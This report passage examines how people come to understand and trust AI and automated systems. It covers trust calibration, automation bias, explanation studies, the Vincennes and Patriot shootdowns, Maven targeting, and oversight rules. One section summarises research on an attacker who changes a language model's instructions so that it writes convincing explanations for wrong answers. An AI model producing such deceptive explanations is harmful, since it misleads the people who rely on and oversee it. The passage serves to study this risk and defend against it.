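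The evidence is weakest for training people and machines as a team. Puscas reports that a growing body of research recommends it, because operators have to understand their own role, the AI system, and how to work with both the system and their human colleagues. Human teams tend to perform better when their members have similar mental models of the task and of each other. But according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), it is unclear how and under what conditions such models form when one member is an AI.

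Practice may also help less when people think a teammate is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams did better than teams with a supposed AI member, who was secretly a human expert. Both kinds of team did about equally well on easy tasks, but the all-human teams seemed to gain more from experience. Because the supposed AI was skilled, a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the gap. The study can't show whether people would adapt better to a machine they had worked with for months.

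Training together also requires the system to stay the same for long enough. If a crew practises with one version of the detector and goes into combat with another, some of what the crew learned will be wrong. Puscas says that forces may have to change how often they update their training. They could schedule it around updates to the system, giving the crew a short test after each one with images on which the old and new versions give different results.

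## How does trust affect understanding?

As crew members practise with the launcher detector, they decide how far to trust it, and that affects what they learn next. An operator who is sure the detector is right has little reason to look closely at the truck, so she may never find out that the detector confuses crane trucks with launchers. If she is sure it is wrong, she will ignore it and never find out when it is useful. Explanations also change how much she trusts the detector, sometimes without giving her any evidence about whether the label is correct.

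### Matching trust to reliability

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always follow from trust. An operator who distrusts the detector may still accept its labels if she has no time to check them.

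According to Lee and See, people base their trust on a system's performance, process and purpose. For the launcher detector, these are its record of right and wrong labels, how it produces them, and what its designers intended it to do. An operator who knows only the record may keep trusting the detector when snow falls. If she also knows that most launchers in its training photographs stood on sand, she has a reason to doubt its labels in snow.

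Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes with the system's reliability, and specificity, which is whether that trust applies to a particular part of the system at a particular time.

In an invented example, the detector labels 95% of vehicles correctly on clear days and 65% in snow, and half of the vehicles appear in snow. An operator who expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct about the average. But she trusts it too little on clear days and too much in snow, so she spends time checking correct labels and accepts wrong ones. To adjust her trust to the conditions, she has to know that the detector is less accurate in snow, which is part of understanding the system.

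### How trust reduces checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on how people use machines that are usually right. Complacency means monitoring the machine less than the situation requires. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice.

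Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems to attention. A busy person looks mostly at the tasks that only she can do, and less at the one the machine is handling. In a 1993 experiment, people controlled a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, they missed very few. In a later experiment, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at the radar display less.

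In other studies that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, some people followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had opened the information that contradicted it. Both experts and novices were prone to complacency, and practice alone did not remove it.

Rare checking doesn't prove that someone is complacent. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied control rooms, argued that researchers must work out how often a person should check before they can say she checks too little. Because checking takes time, an operator who examines one label in fifty may be checking too little for one detector but enough for a more reliable one.

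### Distrust after a visible error

People may also trust a system too little after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and they chose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

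These were simple statistical models, but the attitude may be more general. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes "all-or-none thinking", the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. It proposes that such general beliefs matter less as someone learns more about a particular system.

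A person who has given up on a system stops learning about it. Suppose the operator sees the detector mislabel a crane truck in low sun and ignores it from then on. She no longer compares its labels with what the vehicles turn out to be, so she cannot discover that it is reliable at midday. An explanation that linked the error to the low sun could help her limit her distrust to those conditions.

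### Does an explanation make people more discerning?

Designers hope that explanations will make people accept more of a system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 crowd workers in the United States. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model.

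Many earlier experiments used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the logic questions.

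Some participants in the main experiment saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument that a researcher had prepared for the logic questions. On every task, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer.

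Although the averages were nearly identical, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, because they accepted its answer more often. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could get those reviews right on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

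Bansal and colleagues also tried a design that gave reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Low confidence was a poor predictor of error, since the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was least confident. On logic questions, someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the correct one.

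### Explanations with no content

An explanation may persuade people even if it gives them no information. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing.

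In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar effect with software. They asked 30 Germans with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother with a mock nutrition app, whose recommendations the researchers had written in advance. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as a message that the app needed their mother's details because the algorithm needed them. On most questions about trust, the typical answer was higher with either kind of explanation than with none.

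For lunch, the app recommended a salad, although the mother disliked it. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten who saw empty explanations did, as did four of the ten who saw real ones. With such small groups, the difference could be due to chance. The empty explanation for the meals was also not quite empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and people may have responded to that.

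In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger experiment that also measured what people learned. They asked 189 Americans, recruited online, to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a state pension. A calculator supplied the right answers, and the researchers wrote the explanations. Participants practised on ten cases with useful explanations, empty ones or none, and then solved ten more without help.

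People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those who read useful ones made smaller errors on the test than those who read empty ones. They also earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations did not improve results compared with no explanation. A satisfaction survey alone would therefore have missed the benefit of useful explanations.

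Poor explanations don't always increase trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

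A full explanation can lower people's trust in a system even when the system is trustworthy. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software that plans its actions from explicit beliefs and goals. People trusted the software less when they read a full explanation than when they read none, perhaps because the full explanation was too long or complex. They trusted it more when the explanation covered only why it had chosen one action rather than another. The software was trustworthy in every case, so the differences in trust came from how much the explanation included.

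### Clinicians and a biased model

The randomised study of 457 clinicians mentioned earlier is one of the clearest tests of whether explanations protect professionals from a bad model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023.

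Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without help, then three with a sound AI model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For the remaining patient, they received advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-rays the AI based its predictions on.

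Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with each model.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The sound model improved the clinicians' accuracy a little, and the biased model reduced it by much more. When clinicians used the biased model, their accuracy was about 2.3 percentage points higher with heat maps than without them. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have lowered accuracy slightly or raised it a fair amount. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without any model.

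The biased models used shortcuts. One tended to predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Another associated heart failure with being overweight, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its heat maps highlighted body fat.

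To interpret the clue on the screen, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay over bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of infection. Many had no reason to look for this. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the participants did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

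Going by these averages, a few bad predictions could cancel the benefit of many good ones. Without heat maps, clinicians gained 2.9 points from the sound model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. If the two effects simply add up, clinicians would do better without AI once more than about one in five predictions came from the biased model. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three, but the differences behind that improvement may be due to chance.

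The study used written cases, so clinicians could not examine a patient or order another test. They also saw only one kind of explanation. A later result suggests that heat maps add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

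### Explanations written to mislead

The biased models in the *JAMA* study produced heat maps that revealed their shortcuts, but a language model can write a reasonable-sounding case for almost any answer, and somebody could use that to attack a system. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who leaves a system's wrong answer alone and changes only the explanation, for example by altering the instructions to the language model that writes it.

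The researchers took exam questions in subjects from medicine to history and had Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. They varied the explanations' reasoning style, use of citations or proofs, tone and layout. Each of 205 people, from an American university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw 40 questions with the AI's answers and explanations, and 30 of the answers were wrong. For each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

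People said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of the ratings. In those ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, so the explanations barely helped people tell the two apart. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Knowing the subject helped here, as it did in the experiment on science problems.

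Across all ratings, people trusted right answers somewhat more than wrong ones, with averages of about 4.8 and 4.4. Trust was nearly equal only among those who relied on the explanation. In politics and history, wrong answers got much lower ratings than right ones (3.71 compared with 5.00), but in biology and medicine they got higher ones (5.10 compared with 4.76). Wrong answers also got higher ratings than right ones on the hardest questions.

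Fan and colleagues report that people who were less familiar with AI were more vulnerable. The figures don't bear this out.

| Familiarity with AI | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.68 | 4.60 | 38 |
| Slight | 4.31 | 4.97 | 609 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 4.79 | 3,822 |
| High | 4.46 | 4.81 | 2,883 |
| Expert | 4.17 | 4.59 | 187 |

Each person saw 40 questions, so the 38 ratings in the top row amount to about one participant, and the 187 in the bottom row to about five. Neither row shows a statistically significant difference between right and wrong answers. In the three larger groups, people with slight familiarity were best at telling right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't fit Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people with a little background in AI are the most prone to automation bias, although the two experiments measured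 different things.

People's general attitude to AI may have mattered more. Those who somewhat distrusted AI at the start rated wrong answers 0.54 points lower than right ones, while those who somewhat trusted it rated them only 0.32 points lower. We would expect this if trusting people look less closely. People who strongly distrusted AI rated wrong and right answers almost equally low, at 3.65 and 3.60, so their distrust didn't help them tell the two apart. However, there were only about four of them, and the few people who strongly trusted AI showed the largest gap between right and wrong answers.

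The experiment measured stated trust rather than decisions. The researchers also removed explanations that a language model rated as untrustworthy, which would make the right and wrong ones more alike, though a real attacker could filter them the same way. The most convincing explanations tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone, much as an expert would. However, each of the 126 style combinations received about 60 ratings, so their exact ranking means little.

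### When explanations improve calibration

Explanations can still help people calibrate their trust. In the maze experiments, people could easily see that the AI was wrong when its highlighted path ran through a wall, and over-reliance fell. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes cases in which both the AI and people without medical training had misjudged a radiology report. After seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction, people corrected their own judgement.

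An explanation can help people calibrate their trust in a system only if it looks worse when the system is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a detector labels 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, and the manufacturer can offer either a fluent written rationale or an arrow pointing to the tube.

| | Convincing when the label is right | Convincing when the label is wrong | Share of convincing cases that are right |
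|---|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80% |
| Arrow | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 92% |

The rationale is equally convincing whether the label is right or wrong, so an operator who finds it convincing should be exactly as confident in the label as before she read it. Her reaction to the arrow should change her confidence, because the label is right 92% of the time when she finds the arrow convincing and in only 8 of 22 cases (36%) when she doesn't.

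For this to work, the explanation has to reflect what the system did. A language model that generates arguments for whatever answer it is given will produce good ones for wrong answers too. The observer must also be able to recognise a flaw when she sees one, which many clinicians failed to do when the heat map marked bone. Checking has to take less effort than doing the task herself, or she will probably skip it. She also needs a way to act on her doubt, such as making her own judgement or having the drone make a second pass. Otherwise she may doubt the system without being able to improve on it, like the people who doubted the AI's answer to a logic question but couldn't find a better one.

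These conditions are hardest to meet where people most want help from AI. If an operator could easily tell from a tube whether a truck was a launcher, she would hardly need the detector. Explanations are most useful for calibration when a person couldn't quickly find the answer herself but can quickly see that a proposed answer is wrong.

### Why more trust is a poor goal

Explanations can increase users' trust, and developers often say they should. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But trust in a wrong answer counts towards such a correlation as much as trust in a right one. In the example above, the written rationale convinces the operator 90 times out of 100 and the arrow only 78 times, so a manufacturer who wanted to increase trust would choose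 the rationale.

More trust sometimes helps. People who stopped using a reliable model after one mistake would do better if they trusted it again. Even a purely persuasive explanation can raise people's accuracy if the system is usually right, because most of the extra labels they accept will be correct. But this advantage can reverse over new terrain where the detector is less accurate, as in the earlier comparison of two explanations for the launcher detector.

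Like other self-ratings, stated trust can fail to reflect differences in what people do. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people reported similar trust in a classifier with 97% accuracy whether its explanations were faithful or random, but they followed its advice more often when the explanations were faithful.

When a detector's label is wrong, an explanation succeeds if it makes the operator trust the detector less. A buyer should therefore ask for explanations that help operators rely on the detector appropriately, instead of explanations that increase trust.

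## What happened when military operators misread their systems?

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong answer cost people at most a few cents, but military records describe operators who thought their lives were at stake. One of the most detailed records is about a US Navy ship that shot down an airliner in 1988.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers, displays and weapons. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his findings make up most of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

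The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The missiles hit the plane about seven minutes after takeoff. Investigators reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and found that the crew had been wrong about several important things.

| | What the data showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
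| Transponder code | A code in the mode that airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Rising all the way, to 13,500 feet | Falling as the aircraft came close |
| Speed at the end | About 380 knots | 445 knots, in the ship's later report |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from the centre | Veering off its route to attack |

The mistake about the code came from a setting on one panel. Warships send aircraft a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The operator responsible for identifying aircraft selected the Airbus on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas. The area from which his panel collected replies did not move with the plane, so for almost 90 seconds the panel kept collecting replies from the airport. The investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code,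 and that atmospheric conditions carried the signal unusually far. The operator reported a possible F-14 on the ship's internal voice circuit, and a crew member added that label to the large screens.

Aegis itself had not identified the aircraft as a fighter. Its main computers never linked the military code to the Airbus, and the system could not recognise types of aircraft. To interpret the code correctly, the operator had to remember that his panel displayed any reply from the chosen area, whichever aircraft had sent it. He had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

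When the Airbus was about 15 miles away, the crew member who kept the commanders informed began to call out that it was descending. The figures on his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. He later said of the people who gave it, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers was using the large screens to follow the gunboats, and they could not display an aircraft's current altitude. He decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

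### Did the display mislead the crew?

In her study of interfaces, Puscas writes that an overly complex display made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship when it was moving away, and that the crew trusted Aegis too much. The investigation supports only part of this account. The consoles displayed the correct altitude, and the airliner was getting closer as it climbed, from 47 nautical miles away when the radar first detected it to 8 when the missiles hit.

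The crew also mostly put their trust in one another rather than in the equipment. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis's computers. However, the crew accepted a stray reading from one panel without finding out where it came from, so Puscas is partly right about trust in the equipment.

According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, leaks from the inquiry blamed overwrought sailors who had misread the radar data. Navy medical specialists who advised Fogarty suggested a psychological cause they called "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is coming may unconsciously reject or distort information that doesn't fit.

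Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the crew member called out the aircraft's distance and his listeners took it for altitude, or that he confused the two figures on his console. An approaching aircraft's distance always falls, so either mistake would have sounded like a descent. Stress could have contributed to either mistake, and so could the console display, which listed distance and altitude among about ten other details.

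The officials found that Aegis had worked as designed, but they still wanted to change the design. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens, and asked the navy to find a way to make the identification panel follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought captains needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

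It seems that the right information was on the ship but took effort to find, and that people who were busy and expecting an attack did not look for it. Better displays would have reduced that effort, but they might not have made anyone doubt a colleague.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because they would still have treated the aircraft as unidentified and assumed it was hostile. It was also heading towards the ship and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

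### Which factors does the Vincennes record support?

The evidence is strongest for cognitive load. When one of the ship's guns jammed, the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, throwing books and equipment off desks. The officer advising Rogers on air defence also had to report by radio on both the boats and the aircraft. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that it was hard to pass on information.

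Experience may have misled the crew too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew that learned from these encounters would expect an aircraft it challenged to be military. Crews had little practice with airliners that looked like a threat, although they saw airliners constantly. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in one week that July.

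The ship had not been in combat before that day. Rogers had moved his most experienced air-defence officer to a seat beside him, so a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for the post ran the air-defence consoles. The crew member who called out the altitudes saw this officer as a weak leader and took on a leading role himself, which made others less likely to correct him.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Two of its crew recalled judging the aircraft to be an airliner carrying pilgrims, and several saw it climbing. Its captain decided that the aircraft was no threat after considering how far from his ship it would pass, how poorly an F-14 could attack ships, the absence of radar signals from the aircraft and what had happened in earlier encounters. His decision did not depend on knowing that it was an airliner.

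People on the *Sides*, a nearby ship, were able to interpret the aircraft correctly at the time. But the *Sides* was not fighting the gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading towards it, so comparing it with the *Vincennes* can't separate the effect of workload from the effect of danger.

### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot system detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures" (2017).

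The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, published a short summary of its findings and kept the full report secret. Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's. Three aircrew died. Patriot crews who believed these classifications would have thought a missile was coming, in one case straight at them. The summary does not describe what either crew saw on its screens or what anyone there thought.

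In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked his aircraft first.

The Board found three main problems. The system that should have identified friendly aircraft by their transponder replies performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and command posts, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's displays, software and operating rules did not suit this war. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

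That training made sense for the war Patriot's designers expected, in which many missiles would arrive at once and operators would have no time to examine each one. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The 11 targets in the summary were those nine missiles and two friendly aircraft.

If 900 missiles had come instead of nine, and Patriot had still fired on two friendly aircraft, an operator who accepted every classification would have been wrong about two targets in 902, or roughly one in 450, instead of two in 11. She could trust the same software much more in the war with many missiles. As with the launcher detector, an operator has to know how common real targets are before she can calibrate her trust.

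In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work on army air defence as an engineering psychologist. Puscas quotes his view that the human side of autonomous operations, meaning how people and machines work together, is the most problematic part. She also cites him, among others, for her claim that supervisors can't pay constant attention to a system, a problem Bainbridge had described among her ironies of automation.

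The public evidence that trust was a factor is strong, because the Board says directly what operators learned in training. The Board also criticises the displays but doesn't say what was wrong with them. Training for heavy missile attacks gave crews the wrong kind of experience for skies full of friendly aircraft. The summary doesn't show whether the crews were overloaded or lacked expertise.

The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. More control alone may not be enough, because an operator who doubted a classification would still have had an unreliable transponder check and poor links to anyone who could see the aircraft on another radar. More human involvement could also slow the defence during a heavy attack. Patriot did its main job well in Iraq, where none of the nine attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among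 coalition forces.

### Maven in the war with Iran, 2026

Aegis and Patriot track objects already in the air. The Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, helps the US military find targets. It combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, and puts possible targets in a queue for commanders to consider.

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Maven ran with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Lyngaas reported in May, in CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the US military had used AI more in this war than in any earlier conflict. Several people familiar with the operations told him that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets far faster than any human could.

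GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises an account by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject. Maven now receives more than 179 streams of data. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and can now process 5,000. Processing a target doesn't mean attacking it, but someone has to review any target that goes forward. If the same staff had to review five times as many targets in the same time, a five-minute check (an invented figure) would have to take one minute.

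Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later accepted it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the machine had chosen them. This looks like automation bias, but Manson doesn't report how many of the targets were wrong or whether the targeter would have rejected any after a closer look. The account also gives no date or place, so it isn't evidence about a particular strike in Iran.

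"We follow the law and humans make decisions," the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee, according to Lyngaas. A Pentagon official added that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully.

This is compatible with Manson's account, because a person who clicks "accept" has made a decision. It remains unclear how much that person knew about the target at the time. Figures on how often reviewers reject correct and incorrect nominations would help answer this, but none of the official statements in these reports includes them.

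Witnesses raised the same issue on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems can always recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and said that AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

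Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked policymakers to consider how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. The witnesses gave reasons to worry about approval under time pressure, but Oliverio does not report that any of them presented measurements.

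Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI contributed to an American strike in February that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media reported that the strike killed at least 168 children. In May, Lyngaas wrote that the Pentagon was investigating and that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part in the error. He thought the commander who approved the strike had probably received bad information, which can happen with or without AI. This reporting does not establish that an AI system nominated the school as a target or that an operator misread such a system.

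The public record on Maven therefore contains no confirmed misreading like those on the *Vincennes*. Manson's account makes misplaced trust, lack of time and an uninformative interface plausible concerns, but much of the evidence for them is one man's experience, reported secondhand. The account doesn't cover how reviewers' expertise affects their decisions.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

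Investigators know how an event ended, so they easily spot the clues that would have prevented it. Anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will notice its civilian code and rising altitude. Rogers also had to weigh real clues that suggested the plane was hostile, such as the intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend and the lack of any reply to his crew's radio calls. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, but his silence seemed hostile to the crew.

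Memory is also unreliable after a disaster. One console operator on the *Vincennes* recalled the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and at 7,800 feet when it was 10 miles away. The recorded altitudes were 8,400 and 12,950 feet. The investigators found that another crew member's figure of 7,800 feet matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, they might have concluded that the airliner had descended before it was hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the plane was diving outside its air corridor.

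Case studies also lack a comparison group. Investigators write long reports on accidents, but nobody investigates most of the misreadings that cause no harm. In June 1988, another American ship challenged a British airliner that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested. Without a count of harmless errors and correct decisions, nobody can work out how often crews misread their displays or how much a particular factor raises the risk.

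Secrecy further limits the evidence, since the public version of the *Vincennes* report leaves out names, intelligence and most of the rules on when to fire. Investigators could not extract the records of exactly how Rogers used his console, so even the full file lacks them. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. In all three cases, the military also had an interest in how the public judged its people and equipment.

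Unlike Maven, the two older systems automated some tasks without learning from data as a language model does. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that automated air defences can complete an attack without human help, but only in narrow conditions that people have defined in advance. Maven leaves the attack to people but helps them judge what to attack, and Summers considers this role harder to oversee.

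Puscas points out, though, that users can't always tell whether a system is automated or autonomous, and may face very similar problems with both. Passing on a report without checking it is probably as dangerous with Maven as with Aegis. But errors may be harder to fix in a more complex AI system. Investigators traced the false F-14 code to a setting on one panel, and engineers could look for a way to change it. As Chapa told the hearing, it can be hard to reconstruct how such a system arrived at a recommendation, so an investigator may find no single setting to correct.

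## Who has to understand a military or other high-stakes system?

Investigators work out what each person should have known about a system after an accident, but governments and buyers have to decide this in advance. They need a rule that specifies who must understand the system and includes a test that person can pass or fail. Most of the main American, British, NATO and EU rules specify who must understand the system, but none sets the level of understanding required to pass.

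### What existing rules require

US Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021, and the UK's Ministry of Defence published its own in 2022. The EU's AI Act (2024) covers civilian uses.

| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators | The weapon's interface |
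| UK principles | "Relevant individuals" | AI systems and their outputs |
| NATO principles | Nobody in particular | AI applications |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers, such as a hospital | The output, well enough to use it properly |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee the system | Its capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output |

The American phrase "readily understandable to trained operators" concerns only the interface. An operator could understand every symbol on the launcher detector's console and still not know that the detector fails in snow. To address this, the directive also requires realistic tests and training. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, President Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

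A change to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine may affect operators sooner. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the doctrine was revised in April 2026 and now anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. Operators would then have to watch a machine and step in when it fails, a job Bainbridge thought people do badly. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on relying on AI but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

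The British principles come closest to treating understanding as a relation between a person and a system. How much someone has to understand depends on her role, and designers have to plan for that understanding from the start. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, but in those cases it must be able to audit the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for them. However, the words "relevant" and "appropriately" let the ministry decide after an accident who should have understood what. NATO's wording is even looser because it doesn't specify who has to understand the system.

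The two EU articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and overrule or stop it. A hospital could test for these abilities, for example by checking whether its radiologists reject a planted false alarm. Article 86 adds another observer, the person affected, who can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in certain decisions.

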